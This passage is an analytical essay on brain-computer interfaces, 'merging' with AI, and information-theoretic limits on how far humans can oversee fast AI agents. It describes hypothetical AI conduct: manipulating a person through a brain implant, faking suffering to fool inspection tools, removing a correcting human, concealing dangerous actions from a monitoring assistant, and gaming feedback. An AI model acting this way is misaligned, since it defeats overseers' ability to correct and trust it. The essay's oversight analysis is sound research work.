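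The plan for steering would also put a second model between the user and the one she is trying to steer, because OpenAI expects AI to interpret her intent from "limited and noisy signals". Suppose she wants one of 1,024 possible commands, which takes ten bits to single out. If her brain signal supplies four of those bits, the interpreting model has to fill in the other six from its predictions of what she wants. The command may feel like hers and often be right, but much of it would come from the model. A typed sentence can also be ambiguous, but she can read it before she sends it.

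### What a merged person would actually do

niplav passes on a division of the possible uses of brain-computer interfaces in AI safety into three. The first is enhancement, which means making people better at thinking. A device might let someone look up facts in the middle of a conversation, hold eleven things in mind at once instead of seven, or send a colleague a whole mental model instead of explaining it. The second is merging. The third is to help with alignment by collecting better data about people, from which an AI could learn what they value.

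The third use is the least dramatic and does not require merging people with AI, or even keeping a person in the loop. Text and images capture only a small part of what people think and intend, and brain recordings might capture more. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes two ways to use them. Researchers could label a large collection of recordings with the values and traits they reflect and train a model on it, after which the people recorded would not need to stay involved. Or an AI could propose actions to people and use their brain responses as a live reward signal.

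The sixteen researchers and specialists at that workshop also ranked six uses of neurotechnology. They judged the most helpful ones to be the slowest to develop and the least feasible. They thought cyborgism, which in their version could include recordings of brain activity, would also be slow and difficult, but not especially helpful. The rankings are informed guesses at best, since the workshop lasted two hours and the organisers ranked the costs themselves because nobody else wanted to.

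Merging is harder to define. niplav could not find a clear public explanation of how it was supposed to work, so niplav described how it might work mechanically. The person could supply the system with values, approval, part of its thinking, or an override, each of which involves a different signal.

If she supplies values, the AI shows her a set of possible outcomes, the device reads how desirable she finds each one, and the AI treats her reaction as its reward. In niplav's version, the AI looks for the action *a* that gives the highest probability *P*(*o* | *a*) of reaching the outcome *o* that she rated best. An ordinary screen can show her the outcomes, so the device only needs to read from her brain. A more ambitious version would find the part of the brain that stores a person's values and connect the AI to it directly. niplav doubts this would work, because the brain probably doesn't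 separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. In the simpler version, the AI gets her reaction to a description of an outcome, and if it also writes the descriptions, it may learn to write appealing ones.

The agent niplav has in mind is "approval-directed", meaning it chooses actions by whether its overseer would approve of them. The overseer would judge its steps more than its results. She would receive its reasoning as it happened and send back her approval or alarm, so that the agent could drop a line of thought she disliked. She might notice it trying to hide one thought inside another. This would be a faster way to read a model's reasoning, but it still depends on that reasoning being readable. If a model does more of its thinking without words, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does, somebody has to translate that thinking into something a person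 can understand before any device can deliver it.

She could also do part of the thinking herself. The designers would look for the component most likely to go wrong and replace it with a person. niplav's main example is long-term planning. The AI would send her a description of the situation, she would return a plan, and the AI would handle only the short steps. For the password page, she would decide which parts of the program to change and in what order, and the machine would write the code. Or, if people decided that AI should not learn to model human beings, the system could ask her how users were likely to react and act on her answer. Signals would pass constantly in both directions. This resembles the chain of components described earlier.

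The last option is an override, with which the person could replace the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Her signal goes only from brain to machine, and the machine has to obey it. She still needs to know what the agent is doing to tell when to step in. niplav also mentions a version in which the agent takes its policies directly from some part of her brain.

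The four arrangements give the person different amounts of control. Someone who supplies values may never see how the AI pursues them, while someone who does the planning determines much of what happens but becomes the slowest part of the system. Both of these arrangements could be described as "merging with AI".

### Faster, but for how long?

niplav's main objection is that a person with a keyboard can already do all of these things. She can rate outcomes, approve reasoning, write plans and overrule an agent. A brain-computer interface would let her do them faster and perhaps take in more information, but if none of them makes an AI safe when she does it slowly, doing it quickly won't make the AI much safer.

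The objection is a little too strong. A device might record reactions that a person could not report however fast she typed, because she doesn't notice them or has no words for them. If those reactions reflect her values, recording them adds new information rather than just speeding up communication. This supports the proposal to collect better data about people. It gives much less support to using a device for approval or overrides, where the message is short and the difficulty is deciding what it should be.

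Faster interaction is still worth having, so niplav also asks how long the benefit would last. A twofold gain for the person disappears as soon as the AI becomes twice as fast. Suppose an agent produces 100 pages of reasoning and code an hour and its supervisor can check ten. An implant that doubles her speed lets her check a fifth of the work instead of a tenth. If a new agent then produces 200 pages an hour, she is back to checking a tenth.

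More generally, if the device multiplies her speed by *k* and the AI's output doubles every *T* months, her advantage lasts *T* log₂ *k* months. If the output doubles once a year, a twofold gain lasts a year, a tenfold gain a little over three years, and a thousandfold gain about ten. niplav chose a factor of two only as an illustration, and Musk was hoping for many orders of magnitude, but each extra year requires another doubling of what the person can do. The calculation also favors the implant because it counts only pages. If the new agent is more intelligent as well as faster, its plans may be too difficult for her to judge at any reading speed.

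A temporary gain could still be valuable if it came at the right moment. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, the AI researcher Carl Shulman (2023) argued that enhanced people could not keep up with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, for more than a few weeks or months. AI research would keep improving the machines while brains stayed much the same, until a human-AI cyborg was "basically" an AI system. He concluded that the benefit would have to come mainly from better early decisions, such as aligning the first AGI. For instance, someone who thought more clearly than anyone alive today might work out how to build a machine that reliably accepts correction, and that solution would still be useful after machines had overtaken her.

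That is a good reason to want enhancement, but not a reason to keep people merged with AI permanently. The argument also depends on the technology arriving in time. In 2017 Musk said that people without disabilities would be able to use such an interface in about eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for people with disabilities. The science fiction writer Ramez Naam, whom Urban also interviewed, thought it might take fifty. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* rejected Musk's timeline outright. Near the end of the period Musk gave, Neuralink was still enrolling people with severe paralysis in a trial of whether its implant helps them use computers (John-Anyaehie, 2026, *Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control*). The workshop participants also worried that the most useful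 devices would arrive after AGI.

### Giving an AI access to the brain

A device that writes to the brain gives the AI a channel to the person as well as giving the person one to the AI, which is questionable if nobody knows whether the AI is trustworthy. niplav argues that such an AI could use this access to take control of the person and make her help it, for example by running more copies of it on other computers. Limiting its access to a few bits and a small region might not be enough, because brain regions aren't isolated from each other. People have also had a very long time to get used to manipulation through speech, but have no comparable experience of attacks on their neurons.

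Urban, who was mostly enthusiastic, called the passage on this danger the scariest in his article. He was thinking of human hackers, who might break into the device and change how its owner voted or what she wanted without her knowing. This problem is harder than the one with Loom, where a user's tastes may shift after hundreds of pages of model-written text. The Loom user can at least reread those pages, but a changed brain signal might leave the device's owner nothing to examine.

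An obvious reply is to build devices that only read from the brain. Altman seems to favor this. He said he "would definitely not sew something to my brain", but would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, adding "Maybe I want read-only", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*. niplav agrees that a read-only device removes the danger of direct takeover, but the AI would still learn more about human psychology and could still influence the person through what she sees. niplav imagines an AI that understands the tools researchers use to inspect it and changes itself so that the tools display something emotionally moving, such as signs that it is suffering.

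A read-only device could collect data about people and let a person supply values or an override while watching a screen. It would not convey information from an AI to that person any faster, so it would not improve verification. It would also give up most of what Musk wanted, since an AI can hardly feel like part of someone's mind if it can't put anything into it. Merge Labs may not stop at reading, however. Mikhail Shapiro, one of its scientific founders, told Core Memory that ultrasound could potentially modulate brain activity too, and his co-founder Sumner Norman wants to interact with the whole of a person's experience, "both input and output".

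### Why an AI might remove the person

The last objection applies even to a perfect read-only device. Suppose the AI tries to achieve a goal as fully as it can, and the goal conflicts with what the person wants. If she corrects it with probability *q*, and each correction reduces what it achieves by *c*, then keeping her in the loop reduces what it achieves by *qc* on average. The AI does better without her unless she contributes more than that. It could remove her influence without harming her, by ignoring her signal or learning to show her only things she approves of. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or does not maximise a goal, and nobody yet knows how to specify the second kind of AI exactly.

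Cyborgism tried to use this exception by pairing the person with a base model that had no goal of its own. The brain proposals usually don't specify what kind of AI the person would be connected to. Musk would answer that a merged AI has no reason to remove the person because the person is part of it. That assumes the merge has already given the person and the AI the same goals, which is what it was supposed to achieve.

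A better answer is that the AI may have a reason to keep the person. If it can't plan without her, it loses more by removing her than by accepting her corrections. This protects her only until the AI can do the planning itself, and by then AI systems without people may be outcompeting the merged ones anyway. Of the four kinds of input she could provide, only part of the thinking gives a misaligned AI a reason to keep her. The other three, her values, her approval and her override, matter to an AI only if it already cares what she wants.

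As with Loom, people who make AI more powerful could use the same devices. niplav expects the effects to roughly cancel out if the devices make everyone more intelligent but not wiser. niplav sees more hope if a company concerned with alignment got far ahead and supplied only alignment researchers. At Merge Labs, by contrast, Shapiro wants the technology to be "usable by as many people as possible", and the company's backers include OpenAI, which builds some of the most powerful AI.

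## Theory: how far a narrow channel limits control

Musk's case for an implant and the complaint about approval buttons both assume that people lose control of a machine when the channel between them and it is too narrow. How wide the channel must be depends on what can go wrong and how fast. Control theorists and physicists have worked this out for some simple systems, and three of their results make the argument precise. None of these results is about AI agents, so applying any of them to an agent requires further assumptions.

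### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published the law of requisite variety in 1956. The law concerns regulators, which keep a quantity within acceptable limits despite disturbances, as the body does with its temperature. Ashby explained it as a game played on a table of letters. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column cross, and the regulator's goal is to get the same letter every time.

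Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns, and no letter appears twice in the same column. Any one letter then appears at most three times in the whole table, so it can cover at most three rows. Even with perfect play, the nine rows produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. Ashby called the number of possibilities "variety" and usually measured it in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

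*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

Nine disturbances amount to about 3.2 bits of variety and three responses to about 1.6 bits, so at least 1.6 bits of disturbance get through. As *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) states the law, complete control requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the thing it regulates.

Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. One of his exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers together bring him 576,000 bits of reports a day, and he can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. Both channels are too narrow for complete regulation of the enemy's ten million bits a day, and widening only one would not make it possible.

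The law assumes that no letter appears twice in a column, so every disturbance calls for a different response. An emergency stop breaks this condition, because pressing the button leads to the same outcome whatever the agent was about to do: nothing happens. Ashby allowed for such cases. If a letter can appear up to *k* times in a column, the lower limit on the variety of outcomes falls by log *k*. So a single bit can block a thousand different kinds of harm, as long as stopping is safe and the person knows when to press. But it can't turn a bad password page into a good one, because the thousand ways of getting the page wrong need different repairs.

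Ashby stressed that the law is a fact about tables and does not depend on experiment. No invention can break it, but it applies to a real machine only if the table describes that machine correctly.

### What a controller gains by looking

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much a controller benefits from observing the system it controls. They measured disorder by entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify which state the system is in:

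*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A system whose state is certain has an entropy of zero. An "open-loop" controller acts without looking, like a sprinkler on a timer. A "closed-loop" controller observes the system first. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*)

where each Δ*H* is the amount of entropy removed and *I*(*X*; *C*) is the information that the controller has gathered about the system. Each bit gathered lets the controller remove at most one more bit of disorder than it could have removed blind.

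Their simplest example works like a lamp in another room that is equally likely to be on or off. The only button switches the lamp to its other state. Pressing it without looking leaves the odds at fifty-fifty. Someone who looks first gains one bit of information and can then make sure the lamp is off, which removes one bit of uncertainty. With a separate "off" button, she wouldn't need to look.

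The same distinction matters for an agent. Suppose a run has left the password code in one of eight equally likely faulty states. Restoring last night's backup removes all 3 bits of uncertainty without anyone inspecting the code, but also destroys the day's work. If there is no backup and every available repair only turns one state into another, a supervisor who has learned one bit about the fault still leaves at least 2 bits of uncertainty, as much as four equally likely states. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) specifies that the bound applies to a single action, so she can inspect the code again and remove more uncertainty.

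Touchette and Lloyd also note that reducing entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. For example, an agent that always deletes the same wrong file is completely predictable but not under control. Their result therefore gives the least a supervisor must learn, but learning that much doesn't guarantee control.

### Errors that grow until someone corrects them

Neither result so far accounts for time. Many errors grow until they are corrected, as when a car drifts out of its lane, and the data-rate theorem gives the number of bits per second needed to control them.

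Suppose an error grows by a factor λ every second, and the controller knows only that it lies in a range of width *L*. A second later the range has widened to |λ|*L*. A message of *R* bits can identify which of 2ᴿ equal parts of the range contains the error. The controller then cancels the known part of the error, which leaves a range of width |λ|*L*/2ᴿ. The range shrinks only if 2ᴿ is larger than |λ|, which means *R* > log₂|λ|.

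A linear system, in which doubling the error doubles its effects, may have several such errors at once. Engineers call these independent patterns modes, and a mode is unstable if its |λ| is greater than 1. The others fade by themselves and need no correction. The channel can stabilise the whole system only if

*R* > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over the unstable modes.

Various researchers proved versions of this result for systems without random disturbances, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). In *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (2005), Nair and Evans extended it to systems with random disturbances.

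An error that doubles every second has λ = 2, so correcting it takes more than 1 bit a second. Correcting ten independent errors of this kind takes more than 10. If the machine runs 100 times faster, each error doubles 100 times a second, so its λ is 2¹⁰⁰ and correcting it takes more than 100 bits a second. Correcting all ten then takes more than 1,000. By one estimate, human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits a second, so a person could not correct all ten even at the original speed.

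This is the most exact form of the bottleneck argument, but its conclusion depends on how fast the errors grow, and a machine can be very fast without its errors growing quickly. If the ten errors doubled once an hour, slightly more than 10 bits an hour would be enough to control them. Even if they doubled 100 times as fast, controlling them would take only about 0.3 bits a second. λ is hard to estimate for a coding agent. A wrong assumption about how passwords are stored might spread into every file the agent writes afterwards, or the next test might expose it.

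A very coarse signal can be enough to control a system whose errors grow slowly. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, showed that controlling a single error that grows by a factor of *a* each step requires ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 possible messages per step, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down. Below a factor of 2, that is two messages, or one bit per step. The bit tells the controller which side of the target the system is on, and the controller pushes back by half the largest error now possible. If outside disturbances never exceed *B* per step, the error eventually stays within *B*/(1 − *a*/2), which is 4*B* for a growth factor of 1.5 and 20*B* for 1.9. At exactly 2, the controller needs three possible messages, so one bit is no longer enough.

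Real disturbances sometimes exceed any limit set in advance. Kostina and colleagues' scheme therefore occasionally uses a bit to check whether the error is still inside the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and widens the range until it contains the error again.

All of this assumes that messages arrive correctly, but an approver sometimes misreads a request. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that an unreliable channel still needs a capacity, or maximum reliable rate, of at least log₂ λ, but that this may no longer be enough. If the channel can never deliver a message with complete certainty, the chance of an error larger than *m* falls at best like a power of *m*, so very large errors are more likely than if the chance fell exponentially. The paper's second part adds that every unstable mode needs its own reliable stream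 of messages, so one vague warning isn't enough to control ten independent errors.

Delay also matters, because the error keeps growing until the correction arrives. If the error doubles every second and the programmer takes twenty seconds to respond, it grows about a millionfold before her answer has any effect. Still, Kostina and colleagues extend their result to fixed delays, so a slow answer does not in itself make stability impossible.

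An AI agent is a nonlinear system. *Invariance Properties* explains that for such systems the same formula gives the rate needed to hold the system near a single point, if λ comes from a linear approximation there. Keeping the system inside a larger region, or recovering it from anywhere, is a fundamentally different problem. Touchette and Lloyd found a similar condition in one chaotic system, where every action available to the controller increased the uncertainty by at least a certain number of bits per step. The controller therefore had to gain at least that many bits of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. For AI agents, the theorem is best used to identify which quantities matter, since nobody can yet estimate them reliably.

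### Approving, steering and verifying

If a programmer approves 95% of requests, each yes or no carries at most about 0.29 bits. At one answer every twenty seconds, that is 0.014 bits a second. Under the data-rate theorem, a perfectly accurate approver working at this pace could at best contain one error that doubles about every 70 seconds. Even a slow human channel of 10 bits a second would carry 700 times as much. The programmer could send far more without an implant by typing a comment.

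The 0.29 bits per answer is also a maximum. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who rejects 50 at random has the same 95% approval rate, but her answers carry no information about which requests are harmful. Another reviewer rejects 25 of the harmful requests and 25 of the 950 harmless ones. She catches half the harmful requests, and each of her answers carries roughly 0.07 bits about whether a request is harmful, a quarter of the maximum.

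Steering can accomplish much more with few bits. Choosing one of 1,024 plans takes only 10 bits, which a person can supply in about a second at the estimated human rate. Choosing well by reading every plan would take the programmer 34 hours, if each plan fills a page and she reads a page in two minutes. She could instead answer ten questions that each halve the set, such as whether old links should keep working. That would be efficient steering, but she would depend on the machine to have sorted the plans correctly, and she still wouldn't have checked the remaining plan.

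Verifying takes a lot of work because the person has to take in so much information. She needs only 10 bits to report which of 1,024 lines of code contains a fault, but she may have to read every line to find it. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, divides a controller into a sensor, which gathers information, and an actuator, which acts on it. An implant that only reads from the brain improves the actuator but not the sensor.

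Some checking takes less work than this. The programmer can try out the finished password page in a minute, and software can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. But both checks cover only what someone thought to test. For example, a page that resets passwords correctly can also send copies of them to a stranger.

### Recent work on AI oversight

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 apply these results to people overseeing AI, and most of those use Ashby's law only qualitatively. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that anyone in control needs: requisite variety, the ability to set and change goals, sufficiently aligned goals, and a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Its concept of variety includes how often and how forcefully a system can intervene, which brings latency into Ashby's law, but the paper doesn't quantify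 variety in bits.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue against one-off audits of AI agents, because an audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper rightly calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", since a proof would need a count of the disturbances and of the auditor's possible responses. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* points out that a better rule for choosing corrections won't help a regulator that can't receive and send them fast enough. That paper is about designing agents, but the point also applies to supervising them.

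The independent researcher Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, proves a limit for human feedback. In the model, a person forms a judgement about what she wants, then expresses it as a rating or some other signal. The information that gets through can't exceed the smaller of the two stages' capacities. If she can form a judgement worth 5 bits and express 20 bits, the machine receives at most 5, and a device that lets her express 200 doesn't raise that limit. Cao regards judgement as the usual bottleneck, based on cognitive science research. If that is right, the brain-computer proposals would mostly add capacity to expression, where it is usually not needed.

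Suppose there are *M* equally likely things the person might want, and acting on the wrong one counts as complete failure. If the capacity is *C* bits, Cao's result reduces to

probability of failure ≥ 1 − (*C* + 1)/log₂ *M*

With 4 bits of feedback, the machine fails at least half the time when there are 1,024 possible targets, and at least three-quarters of the time when there are about a million. Collecting more training examples of the same kind doesn't help, because each new case still comes with only 4 bits about what the person wants in that case. Cao adds that a model trained beyond this point tends to learn the quirks of the feedback. That would fit reports of models that flatter their users or exploit flaws in how people score them.

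The limit is less severe than it sounds. *C* covers everything the person communicates about one case, so she can raise it by answering more questions, as long as what she wants stays the same in the meantime. The proof also assumes that the context gives no clue to which target she has in mind, whereas real assistants get many clues, such as the rest of the program and the user's earlier requests.

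### When a few bits are enough

Critics can point out that the bottleneck argument assumes a machine that drifts. Under the data-rate theorem, only errors that grow require bits of correction, so an AI whose mistakes fade by themselves needs none. People need only tell it what they want, and tell it again when they change their minds. Ashby described such an arrangement, in which a regulator copes perfectly with every disturbance and whoever sets its target has complete control of the outcome without dealing with any disturbance. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees controls the room's temperature all winter with a few bits. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that people could stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

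The reply is sound if the machine pursues what people want. Correcting slight drift would not take much bandwidth either. If the gap between an AI's goals and people's grew by 1% a day (λ = 1.01), correcting it would take just over 0.014 bits a day, although without correction the gap would grow 38-fold in a year. But somebody has to notice the drift and judge its direction correctly. If an AI behaves well while its goals change, its overseers see nothing to correct, and a wider channel for corrections doesn't help them detect the change.

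Another reply is that a machine with a good model of its user can act on a very short instruction. In the most efficient code, specifying a plan to which the machine already assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. If the machine has seen the programmer's earlier work and gives the plan she wants a probability of one in four, she needs 2 bits instead of 10.

The saving disappears when she wants something unusual. If the machine gives her preferred plan a probability of one in 65,536, describing it takes 16 bits, and a short instruction will probably get her the ordinary plan instead. The reply therefore depends on the machine having an accurate model of her, including where she differs from other people, and using it to serve her. A misaligned machine could use the same model to predict which proposals she will approve without reading.

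The most promising way to verify an agent's work through a narrow channel is to have an AI assistant read it and tell the person what matters. If one of 1,024 commands is dangerous, the assistant needs only 10 bits to point to it, and the programmer reads one command instead of all of them. This is sound in theory, because most of what an agent writes is irrelevant to whether its work is safe, and the programmer loses nothing by skipping it. Experiments on AI-assisted overseers test how well this works in practice.

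The assistant can't give her information that its report omits. Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem Cao also uses, processing a message never adds information about its source. If the assistant leaves out a dangerous command, she can't recover it by reading the report more carefully. She now has to check the assistant instead of the agent. That may be a good exchange, because she can test the assistant slowly, before she relies on it, on cases where she already knows the answer. But this assumes that the assistant behaves in use as it did in testing.

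She can also read some of the raw record herself. If the assistant conceals 1% of the agent's actions, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it conceals one action in 10,000, the chance is 3%, and a single action can do serious damage. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes an alarm that the management theorist Stafford Beer proposed for companies, which goes straight to whoever is accountable without being filtered by managers. An equivalent for agents would bypass the assistant, but it would need its own way of recognising danger.

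Adding a second assistant helps only if the two make different mistakes. Anthropic's automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands planted in its study. Two such checks with independent errors would both miss about 1.2%, but two copies of the same model might miss the same 11%.

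## Theory: whether a system with people in it can compete

According to the competitiveness objection, companies and armies that keep people in the loop will lose to those that don't, however good their oversight is. Even if engineers solved the problem of the channel, and a programmer could follow everything her agent did and correct it in time, she would still think more slowly than the machine. A rival could work faster by leaving people out.

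### From partner to bottleneck

The writer Gwern made the objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly in answer to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could remain a "tool" like Google Maps, which finds the best route and shows it to the driver, who can take it or ask for another. An agent would also drive the car.

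Gwern doubts that people would settle for a tool, because they want results and a tool only gives advice. A trader wants profit, and even an excellent tip is of little use if it is good for only a few microseconds. As the machine improves, the person accounts for more and more of the cost and delay. At some point it becomes worthwhile to replace the person with a much faster or cheaper AI, even if that AI is worse in other respects. The people who remain lose their skills, as drivers do when they follow GPS directions, and eventually they spoil more decisions than they correct.

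Gwern also argues that acting makes a machine better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next. A trial that can stop once the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the data that a fixed-size trial would. A system that must ask a person before each choice loses some of this advantage, even if it only produces advice.

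niplav describes the same change inside a merged system. While the AI is worse than the person at the job, the AI holds the pair back. Once it has overtaken her, she does. Her slower thinking is one reason. The other is that the AI may come to work with concepts that no person uses, and somebody has to translate them before she can contribute. niplav's conclusion is cautious: such systems might not be competitive with AI working alone.

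*We have to Upgrade*, a LessWrong post from March 2023, estimated that people would lose control of AI in about six years but would need about fifteen to upgrade their brains, and it called for more research on brain-computer interfaces to close the gap. Shulman estimated in reply that enhanced people could keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most. He thought the bottleneck was the speed of human thinking, not communication bandwidth, because an AI that was trying to help would understand very well what people meant when they spoke.

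*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about superintelligence, supports Shulman on this point. The eyes already deliver words to the brain quite well. To teach someone faster than she can read, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to her existing beliefs and skills, and nobody is close to knowing how to do that. Shulman's estimate of "weeks or months" is less secure, because he gave no calculation for it and it depends on how quickly AI research would improve AI once AGI existed.

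### How much faster the machine is

Another commenter on the post blamed the difference in speed between silicon and "wet carbon", and linked to an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*. When Critch explains the dangers of AI, he sometimes plays a slow-motion video of a train arriving, in which the people hardly move. He then asks listeners to imagine machines that decide and act 10 million times faster than people, so that one year would be like 10 million years to them. He had tried the argument on about 30 people, showing the video to half of them, and thought that those who watched it spent longer working out for themselves what could go wrong.

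That evidence covers only persuasion. The figure of 10 million seems to come from dividing a processor's billion cycles a second by a neuron's maximum of a hundred or so firings a second. This compares the speed of components, but an AI model needs an enormous number of processor operations to produce one word. Several of Critch's readers rejected the figure, though one called a factor of 100 "totally plausible". Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, writes that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster.

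A 100-fold speed advantage would be enough for the objection. One reader compared it to a war, or a contest between two firms, in which one side gets only four days a year. Another pointed out that faster thinking doesn't speed up the physical world. Moving a drone 100 times as fast would take at least 10,000 times the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. The difference in speed therefore matters most for work done entirely on computers.

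### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the cost of waiting for people. Let *h* be the share of a job's original time that people take, and suppose the machine's part becomes *k* times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If people account for 100 minutes of a 1,000-minute job, making the machine 100 times faster cuts its part from 900 minutes to 9. The whole job then takes 109 minutes, which is about 9 times faster. A rival that uses machines for everything, at the same hundredfold speed, finishes in 10 minutes. If people account for only 1% of the original time, the job takes 19.9 minutes, which is about 50 times faster. However fast the machine gets, the speedup cannot exceed 1/*h*, where *h* is people's share of the original time. This limit is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

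| People's share of the original time | Machine 10 times faster | Machine 100 times faster | Machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The top row is Gwern's own example. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, which buys and sells within fractions of a second, speeding up the rest of the system can at most double its overall speed.

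The incentive to remove people also grows as the machine speeds up. At first, dropping their step from the 1,000-minute job would make it only 11% faster, and a company might well keep them for safety. After the machine has sped up, people take 92% of the time, and dropping their step makes the job about 12 times faster.

People can spend about 10 minutes on the 1,000-minute job and still keep to half the speed of a fully automated rival if machines are 100 times faster, but only about one minute if machines are 1,000 times faster. Nobody can check a job of that size in a minute, so the reviewer has to look at a smaller part of it or rely on an AI assistant to choose what she sees.

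The machine often doesn't have to wait for the person, although Amdahl's law assumes it does. While the programmer reviews one change, her agent can start on another, and a company can hire more reviewers. Each change still has to wait for review, but one person's delay no longer limits the company's total output. However, if agents produce 100 times as much and reviewers check the same share at the same pace, the company has to pay 100 times as many reviewers.

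Keeping people in a system is much less of a disadvantage when another part of the work is slower than they are. Suppose an AI plans a laboratory experiment in an hour, a scientist reviews the plan for two hours, and the experiment runs for a week. Leaving out the scientist would save just over 1% of the time. A company could keep a careful reviewer in its laboratory for years after it had stopped using one for its trades.

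### Cyborg periods

The ACS research group's essay *Cyborg Periods* places the objection in a three-stage history. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, which at most helps a little. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, and teams that combine them beat either alone. In the AI period, people contribute nothing or make things worse. Fields go through these stages at different times, and some may never reach the last stage or may skip the middle one. In 2023 the essay tentatively placed programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period, and chess and Go in the AI period.

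A commenter proposed a more exact test, based on how a project would divide a $1,000 budget between human labour and AI to get the best result. In the human period, all of it goes to human labour. In the cyborg period, both get some, and neither share would fall to zero even if its price changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of it goes to AI, and moving one dollar to people would make the result worse. A company building password pages has reached the AI period when it would rather spend another dollar on computing than on the programmer's attention, even for the hardest decisions.

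People could apply this test to real accounts, and the commenter suggested following the shares over time in trading, coding and advertising. But the test measures what people add to the product, which is different from control. A company might pay someone to label data for an AI that she can't influence. It might also stop paying a reviewer whose only contribution was to prevent a rare disaster that would have hurt other people.

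A cyborg period could matter a great deal even if it is short. People working with AI can do more than people could before, and they have a better idea of what very advanced systems will be like. They will probably also make the key decisions about whether and how to deploy those systems. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course. The essay warns that people could also use their new power unwisely, or use it to widen the inequalities between them.

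Much depends on the order in which AI changes different fields. If it improves alignment research, or people's ability to coordinate, before it automates AI research in general, people will have more help when they need it most. If AI research is automated first, the cyborg periods in other fields may be very short. As in Shulman's case for enhancement, hybrid systems don't have to compete forever if the people in them use the time well.

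### Accepting the machine's move

Some people deny that an AI period can come. A player with a chess program can always play the move it suggests, so the pair should never do worse than the program. The same would apply to a programmer and her agent, or a general and his planning system.

The argument works for someone who accepts every move, but she contributes only her wages and the delay. To contribute more, she must sometimes overrule the machine, and then she can be wrong. Suppose the machine makes a mistake that she could correct in a fraction *q* of decisions. She catches such a mistake with probability *d*, which gains *G*. She also overrules a good decision with probability *e*, which loses *L*, and her time and the delay cost *c* per decision. She improves the result on average only if

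*q d G* > (1 − *q*) *e L* + *c*

The commenter who proposed the $1,000 test mentioned a case in which the person's advice is much worse than the AI's 99.9% of the time, and nobody can reliably identify the other 0.1%. Suppose *q* is 0.001, she catches every mistake, and her time costs nothing. If a needless override does as much harm as a correction does good, she improves on the AI only if she overrules fewer than about one in 1,000 of its good decisions, and few people assigned to check a machine are that disciplined.

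The result changes when mistakes are very harmful. If correcting a mistake gains 100 times what a needless override loses, she can overrule up to 10% of the good decisions and still improve the average. If she catches only 13.6% of the mistakes, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a planted dangerous command, the limit falls to about 1.4%. An inattentive reviewer may still be worth having, but only if she rarely overrules good decisions and the disasters she prevents are bad enough. Employing her helps a company compete only if the company would have had to pay for those disasters.

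Comparing a team of a person and an AI with "the same AI" alone also leaves out what else the person's salary could buy. One reply to the chess argument was that spending a million dollars on computing would probably improve play more than the human player on a top team does. So a team may play as well as its own program would alone and still lose to a rival that spent the salary on a stronger program.

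Gwern makes a similar argument in favour of agents. An agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. A human reviewer likewise needs to be able to tell reliably when to leave the machine alone. Agents don't always learn when not to act either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, so a rival system without people also makes serious mistakes.

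### What people alone can supply

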